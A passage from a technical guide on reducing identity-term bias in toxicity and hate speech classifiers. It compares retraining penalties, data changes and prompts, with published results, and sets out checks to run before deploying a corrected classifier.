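The language model agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd workers did, although it marked more words than either expert. It also marked indirect references, such as "headscarf". A practitioner who relied on the fixed list would have missed most of the protected words.

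The third component, the moderator, changes the training comments in one of five ways. Greco and colleagues retrained BERT on each version and ran the explainer and identifier again. "New" words in the table are protected words that were not among the original 93.

| Change to the training data | Protected words in the top 400 | New | F1 for toxicity | AUC, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | | 0.815 | 0.986 |
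| Delete comments with a protected word | 37 | 21 | 0.816 | 0.981 |
| Delete the word but keep the comment | 40 | 19 | 0.828 | 0.981 |
| Replace it with one of its five closest words | 56 | 20 | 0.812 | 0.983 |
| Add a copy with each of its five closest words | 80 | 30 | 0.783 | 0.981 |
| Replace it with a more general word | 51 | 19 | 0.812 | 0.983 |

Deleting comments and deleting words worked best, cutting the number of protected words by 60% and 57% respectively. Replacement worked less well, possibly because the words closest to a protected word are often protected words too.

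The gain in accuracy is small and depends on the measure. Deleting comments raised F1, weighted by class size, by 0.8 percentage points, and deleting words raised the F1 in the table by 1.3. But AUC fell under all five strategies. F1 depends on a threshold and AUC doesn't, so part of the gain may come from lower toxicity scores, and a higher threshold could have had the same effect.

Greco and colleagues also ran the classifier on 439,163 company reviews. Among the 400 most important words in the reviews it marked as toxic, 76 were protected words. After they deleted Wikipedia training comments containing those words and retrained the classifier, the number fell by 79%, to 16. The reviews had no toxicity labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier became more accurate on them.

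More than half of the protected words found after deleting comments were new. In a sentiment task on Indian election posts, deleting words removed 14 of the 16 protected words that had predicted negative sentiment, but 14 others replaced them. In their survey of toxic speech detection, Garg and colleagues describe a similar effect, "bias shift", in which replacing words with more general ones moves the bias elsewhere. A developer should therefore expect to repeat the process, and to test the result another way, because the count of protected words doesn't measure error rates.

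Greco and colleagues built NLPGuard on the assumption that a fair classifier doesn't use protected words unless the task requires them. They compare such a classifier to a lender who may not consider an applicant's race. The analogy is weak for comments because a loan application describes the applicant, while a comment that mentions Muslims may have been written by anyone. The word "Muslims" may also be what shows whom the comment attacks.

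The objection is strongest for hate speech, which Ramponi and Tonelli define by its target, a protected group or someone attacked for belonging to one. A classifier that ignored the target couldn't distinguish "I hate women" from "I hate oranges". The assumption is easier to defend for toxicity, since "you are a disgusting idiot" is abusive whoever receives it. But even a toxicity classifier needs the group word to recognize a stereotype. Greco and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the user choose which categories to correct. But their program ignores context, so it treats "black" in "a black desk" as a reference to race.

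The assumption fits comments that only mention a group. "I like this city! There are many black people!" scored 0.53 before the correction and 0.00 after it, while a hostile version still scored 0.98. NLPGuard is therefore a sensible choice for a toxicity classifier with many false positives and no adequate word list. A person should review the list before retraining and remove slurs and ambiguous words. The developer should then test the retrained classifier on attacks that depend on the group named, because a lower count of protected words would look like success even if the classifier missed more of these attacks.

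## Retraining with a penalty on chosen words, and checking any correction

A developer who can retrain a classifier doesn't have to change the training comments. They can change what the training rewards instead. Training normally minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's scores are from the human labels. A penalty adds a second number, which grows with the attributions on listed words:

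total loss = *L* + λ · Σ (*a*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)²

Here *L* is the ordinary loss, and the sum runs over the listed words in a comment. For each word, *a*ᵢ is the attribution and *t*ᵢ is the attribution the developer wants, usually zero for identity terms. The weight λ controls how much the penalty counts.

In an additive classifier, the attribution is the word's weight, so the penalty pushes a weight of 0.88 towards zero. But the training data still link the group with toxicity, so the classifier can recover some accuracy by giving more weight to words that often accompany the group word. The penalty doesn't prevent this unless those words are also on the list.

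### A target of zero for identity terms

Liu and Avci built their penalty from integrated gradients. At each training step, their program scores some comments, computes the attributions, adds the squared attributions of any identity terms to the loss, and adjusts the network to lower the total. They trained a convolutional network, which detects informative sequences of two to four words, on 95,692 Wikipedia comments.

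They tried powers of ten for λ and kept one million, which gave the best F1 score on separate comments. At that strength, an attribution of only 0.001 adds 1 to the loss, whereas a 50/50 prediction has an ordinary loss of 0.69. The penalty therefore practically prevents the network from using the listed words by themselves.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Identity terms replaced by a tag | Penalty |
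|---|---|---|---|
| Average attribution of "gay" | 0.272 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| F1, Wikipedia comments | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.752 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Sum of differences in false positive rate, templates | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Sum of differences in false negative rate, templates | 3.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The score for "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, and the score for "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144. The penalty almost eliminated the differences between groups on the templates without the loss of accuracy that the tag caused.

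The improvement was much smaller on real comments. Among Wikipedia comments with identity terms, false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of all comments, and false negatives rose from 5.7% to 5.8%. The sums in the table also need careful interpretation, because a classifier that flagged no sentences would score zero on both.

Computing integrated gradients at every training step raised the training time from 1 minute to 30. Using 10 steps for the integral instead of 50 cut it to 6 minutes. Liu and Avci also trained a finished classifier with the penalty for two more passes through the data. This nearly removed the template differences as well, but F1 on comments with identity terms fell from 0.692 to 0.660.

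They acknowledge that their classifier also ignores an identity term used as an insult, as in "That's so gay". The target of zero applies to every comment, including those in which the word matters.

### Penalizing a word's average effect

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to let the classifier keep using group words in combination with other words. Their penalty applies to a word's importance averaged over different surroundings:

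φ(*w*) = average of [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*)]

The average is over versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the words near *w*. The quantity *s* is the network's raw score for hate minus its raw score for no hate, before conversion to a probability. Retraining adds α · Σ φ(*w*)² to the loss, where the sum is over the group words in the text and α plays the role of λ.

The earlier example with a name, N, and the word "wrong", W, shows the difference. Suppose W appears in 10% of the sampled surroundings. If N lowers the score by 0.05 without W and raises it by 0.45 with W, its average effect is 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0. The penalty is then zero, although N has a large effect next to W. In the comment with both words, integrated gradients would typically give N a positive attribution, which Liu and Avci's penalty would reduce.

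Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, 2,027 of them hateful. They chose 25 group words from the words that a simple word-count classifier relied on most. To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the same group words and assumed that the articles contained nothing hateful outside quotations. In the table, recall is the share of hateful Gab posts that the classifier caught.

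| Version of BERT | F1, Gab | Recall, Gab | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9 | 66.8% | 22.2% |
| Group words removed | 63.4 | 60.1% | 10.2% |
| Penalty on plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 69.7% | 10.6% |
| Penalty on average effect, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| Penalty on average effect, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4% | 9.9% |

Removing the group words reduced false positives about as much as the stronger penalty did, but only removal made the classifier miss more hate. After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by how much BERT relied on them, while "poisoned" and "blamed" rose several hundred.

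Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*, with less encouraging results. With the weaker penalty on Gab, the share of articles wrongly flagged fell from 29.5% to 25.4%, but results varied so much over the ten training runs that the 95% interval for this drop runs from about −1 to 9 percentage points. Removing the words instead lowered the share to 15.7%. For classifiers trained on Stormfront posts, the stronger penalty cut false positives on news articles from 7.7% to 4.6% in the original experiment, but in the repetition they rose from 8.1% to 9.1%. The idea is sound, but a developer can't assume that a single training run will reproduce the published gain.

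For politicians' names, penalizing the average effect makes more sense than pushing the effect to zero in every comment, because commenters use a few names, such as Hitler, as insults. Leaving those names off the list of penalized words is even simpler.

### A penalty without a word list

A penalty on listed words can fail badly if the list has a gap. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) showed this with a classifier for misogynistic tweets. They trained it with Kennedy and colleagues' penalty, first using all 24 listed words and then with "woman" and "women" removed from the list. They also tested their own penalty, which needs no list.

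| Version of BERT | Subgroup AUC, templates | F1, ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 69.6 |
| Penalty on 24 group words | 78.1% | 57.4 |
| Same penalty without "woman" and "women" | 68.6% | 51.1 |
| Penalty without a list | 80.1% | 70.9 |

With two words missing, the corrected classifier was worse than the uncorrected one at separating hateful from harmless sentences about women.

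The method without a list uses attention weights. Attanasio and colleagues measure how widely word *i* spreads its attention by the entropy

*H*ᵢ = −Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ log *a*ᵢⱼ

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention that word *i* pays to word *j*. If a word spreads its attention evenly over ten words, the entropy is 2.30. If it puts 0.91 on itself and 0.01 on each of the other nine, the entropy is 0.50. (The published method first evens out the weights, which narrows this contrast to 2.30 against 2.25.) The program averages the entropy over all the words in each layer of the network and subtracts α times the sum over the layers from the loss. Training therefore rewards the network for using more context for every word, including words that nobody suspected.

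Entropy can also help find suspect words. In an ordinary classifier, the words with the lowest average entropy included "girls" and "trying" alongside slurs and insults.

The method assumes that narrow attention causes the bias, which is uncertain because researchers disagree about what attention weights show. It hardly helped on Italian tweets, where the subgroup AUC went from 47% to 49%, no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues later tested it on BERT and RoBERTa, where it lowered average individual unfairness in half of their comparisons on the Jigsaw dataset but in only a sixth of those on Civil Comments. These results are too uneven to make the method a default, even though its penalty has the advantage of not needing a word list.

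### Which attributions make good penalties

The early experiments each tested one or two kinds of attribution. Wang and colleagues compared several in the same setting, training BERT and RoBERTa on up to 8,000 comments about race, gender or religion. They left out Kernel SHAP and two other methods because these are hard to use for adjusting a network during training. Integrated gradients took so much time and memory that they tested it only on BERT, and only for race.

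Their penalty is the average reliance on the group words in a comment. They chose its strength from 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, with much smaller values for occlusion, which was sensitive to this setting. For each strength they calculated the harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness on separate comments:

2 · accuracy · (100 − unfairness) / (accuracy + 100 − unfairness)

An accuracy of 78.4 and an unfairness of 3.2 give a score of 86.6. At these values, one point of accuracy counts about one and a half times as much as one point of unfairness. Wang and colleagues think this choice explains why they got better results than an earlier study that tuned the penalty for accuracy alone.

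The penalties consistently narrowed the gap between groups in false negative rates. They also lowered individual unfairness for race and narrowed the accuracy gap for gender. For religion, they narrowed the group gaps in accuracy, false positives and false negatives. Most methods lost little or no accuracy. Attention and gradient times input (summarized by the L2 norm) gave the best overall balance.

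That list of consistent improvements does not include false positives for race and gender, the error that most often motivates a correction. The table shows this problem in the results for integrated gradients, with gaps in percentage points for comments about Black and white people. The L1 version penalizes the absolute values within each word's embedding, and the L2 version penalizes their overall length.

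| Measure | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive gap | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| False negative gap | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

Accuracy fell from 79.0% to between 77.7% and 78.6%. The penalty helped greatly with missed abuse but tripled the difference in wrongly flagged comments. The exact figures are uncertain because the published accuracy gap is identical to the false positive gap for L1 and to the false negative gap for L2, which may be a copying error.

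Wang and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength separately for each measure, so different rows can describe different trained classifiers. A site can deploy only one, so its developer has to choose one strength and check every measure for that classifier. Those results may be worse than the best result in each row.

The list of penalized words mattered less here than in the misogyny experiment. When Wang and colleagues penalized just the five pronouns from their detection test, the correction for gender bias was only slightly weaker. However, those pronouns are unusually common, and the misogyny templates were built around the words missing from that experiment's list.

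A preliminary experiment combined penalties with changes to the training data. Adding swapped copies and an L1 penalty on gradient times input reduced individual unfairness for race to 0.001 points. The published figures for these combinations cover only individual unfairness, which would be zero even for a classifier that gave every comment the same score. They therefore can't rule out a loss of accuracy or wider gaps in error rates.

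### Training explanations to match human markings

More recent work trains the classifier so that its explanations resemble people's. Annotators mark the words that made them call a post hateful, and the penalty is larger the more the classifier's attributions differ from those markings.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, aligned one set of attention weights in BERT with human markings. On the HateXplain posts, the overlap between the classifier's explanations and the human markings was 0.539, compared with 0.222 for the best earlier method. Of the fairness measures, each an AUC that combines the results for all groups, some rose and others fell.

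| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Trained on human markings |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| BPSN AUC (low values suggest false positives) | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| BNSP AUC (low values suggest false negatives) | 0.757 | 0.835 |

The classifier got better at telling attacks on a group from harmless posts about others, but worse at telling harmful from harmless posts about the same group. An older method in the same comparison did better on all three fairness measures despite an overlap of only 0.141, so explanations that look sensible to people are poor evidence of fairness.

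Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, compared LIME, integrated gradients, gradient times input and attention as the basis for such a penalty. Accuracy rose from 78% to at most 80% on HateXplain, and from 84% to at most 86% on posts mixing Hindi and English. The experiment is meant to improve the detection of hate against Muslims, but the results don't include a comparison of error rates between groups.

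Both studies apply the penalty only to posts labeled harmful. A harmless post about Muslims has no marked words, so the penalty never directly trains the classifier to ignore "Muslim" in such posts. This may be why better explanations did so little to reduce false positives in the first study.

### When a correction moves the bias

A correction can improve the measure it targets but do damage elsewhere. The clearest case is in Wang and colleagues' comparison of older corrections, including training on swapped copies of comments. The table shows their results for race on Civil Comments. Because there are only two groups, each gap is the difference between the groups' error rates in percentage points.

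| Model and correction | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 78.4% | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| BERT, balanced by group and label | 78.0% | 2.42 | 10.63 | 4.43 |
| BERT, swapped copies | 76.8% | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| BERT, attention entropy | 79.2% | 0.99 | 11.71 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain prompt | 69.6% | 7.13 | 13.25 | 2.55 |
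| Qwen3-4B, labeled examples | 70.2% | 10.02 | 11.89 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3-4B, asked to imagine a world without bias | 71.2% | 4.03 | 11.62 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-4B, told not to use stereotypes | 70.4% | 4.30 | 11.11 | 2.02 |

Swapped copies cut individual unfairness by 84%, but the false positive gap grew almost twelvefold and the false negative gap nearly doubled. A developer who checked only individual unfairness would have thought the correction worked.

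Small differences in the table could be due to chance, because the test had only 1,000 comments about each group. If 300 of those were toxic, the margin of error for a false negative gap would be around 8 points, far more than the difference between 10.04 and 10.63. The rise to 18.45 is better supported, because both error gaps for race also widened in the other three versions of BERT and RoBERTa that the researchers trained on Civil Comments.

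A likely explanation is that comments about the two groups differ in more than the group word. Training on swapped copies teaches the classifier to give two comments the same score if only the group word differs. But if commenters attack Black and white people in different ways, or raters judge those attacks differently, a classifier that treats the words alike can still miss far more of the abuse aimed at one group than at the other. The problem didn't occur for religion in BERT, where training on swapped copies lowered the false negative gap from 30.9 to 24.1 points and left the false positive gap almost unchanged.

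Instructing Qwen3-4B not to rely on stereotypes did better. It lowered every measure of bias for race in the table and slightly raised accuracy. For religion, it cut the false positive gap from 21.1 to 4.7 points but raised the gap in overall accuracy from 17.4 to 19.3. For gender, the false negative gap rose from 3.7 to 5.2. The instruction reduced individual unfairness for all three small language models tested, on both datasets and for all three kinds of bias. It takes one sentence, so it is worth trying first when the moderator is a language model. Adding labeled examples to the prompt increased Qwen3-4B's individual unfairness for race, gender and religion.

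A newer approach gives the language model specific exceptions instead of a general warning. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes learning written rules that say when a mention of a group is acceptable and where the exception stops. People can read and correct these rules, unlike a network's weights. The rules can still be wrong or incomplete, so they need the same checks as any other correction.

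### Checking a correction before deployment

Before retraining, the developer should write down which measures count, how much each may worsen, and which comments will test them. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to report only the measures that improved. The list should include at least accuracy, each group's false positive and false negative rates at the site's threshold, and the change in score when one group replaces another in a test sentence. Each test sentence should also have a version that names no group, for comparison.

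The developer should also check whether a given score is equally reliable for every group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* argues that later steps, such as choosing a threshold or sending uncertain comments to moderators, depend on how training shaped the scores. A threshold chosen for the old classifier may therefore be wrong for the retrained one.

Comparing groups on different sentences can make a model look more biased than it is. In tests by Wang and Song, a language model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared the same sentences across groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false positives for Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which only some groups' test sentences contained. The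 gaps between groups in missed attacks mostly persisted in the matched comparison, so the choice of sentences does not explain them.

The developer can test the correction on words left off the penalty list. With 50 identity terms, the developer can penalize 40 and keep 10 for testing, including some from each category. If only the 40 improve, the classifier has learned to avoid those particular words and may still react to the groups. The test should also include indirect references such as "same-sex marriage". Ranking the influential words again after retraining may reveal substitutes that gained weight. The developer can check each substitute as Ravuru and Srivastava do, by editing it out of some comments to see whether the prediction changes. For politicians' names, the words left off the list should include both newly elected and established politicians.

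**A correction can make the classifier miss real attacks.** Checking for this requires real attacks on each group, including stereotypes expressed without slurs, because a classifier can catch crude insults without relying on the group word. Suppose the old classifier catches 320 of 400 attacks on a group. The new one misses 35 of those but catches 15 that the old one missed, for a total of 300. The detection rate falls from 80% to 75%, a loss of 5 percentage points. As in a substitution test, the uncertainty comes only from the 50 changed decisions, and the 95% interval for the loss is about 1.6 to 8.4 points.

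Developers should check a correction with a different explanation method from the one used in the penalty, because training can shrink the penalized attributions while the predictions stay biased. If the penalty used attention or integrated gradients, occlusion is a better check. If the attribution on a group word is close to zero but replacing the word with one for another group still changes the score, the developer should trust the change in score over the attribution.

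The developer should repeat the checks after every update, because a new model, new training data, a changed prompt or a new threshold can bring the bias back. Retraining on the same data can also give a different result, as it did across the ten runs in the repetition of the Gab experiment, so the developer must test the exact version that the site will use. Testing every version on the same set of comments makes the versions comparable. A second set, refreshed regularly, guards against tuning the classifier to the first.

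Some results should stop deployment even if the average improves:

- the classifier may be missing more attacks on any group than the agreed limit allows
- the false positive rate for any group, or the gap between groups, has risen beyond its limit
- group words outside the list now raise scores more than they did before
- the explanations look clean, but substitution tests show as much bias as before

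For the first two, the developer should compare the limit with the unfavorable end of the confidence interval, so that a classifier can't pass just because a small test gave an imprecise estimate. With a limit of 3 points, the classifier in the example fails because the loss could be as large as 8.4 points. If the interval had run from −1 to 5 points, the right decision would have been to collect more attacks and test again. The version of BERT trained on swapped copies would have failed on both error gaps for race under any reasonable limit.

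If the new classifier is not deployed, the old one's bias continues to affect users. Until a new one passes, the site can have moderators review comments that the old classifier flags only because of a group word or name. If the new classifier fails because it misses attacks, the developer can try a weaker penalty, or instead add varied harmless comments about the group to the training data. If it fails on words outside the list, the developer can reasonably add those words and retrain, provided that the next test uses words not yet added.
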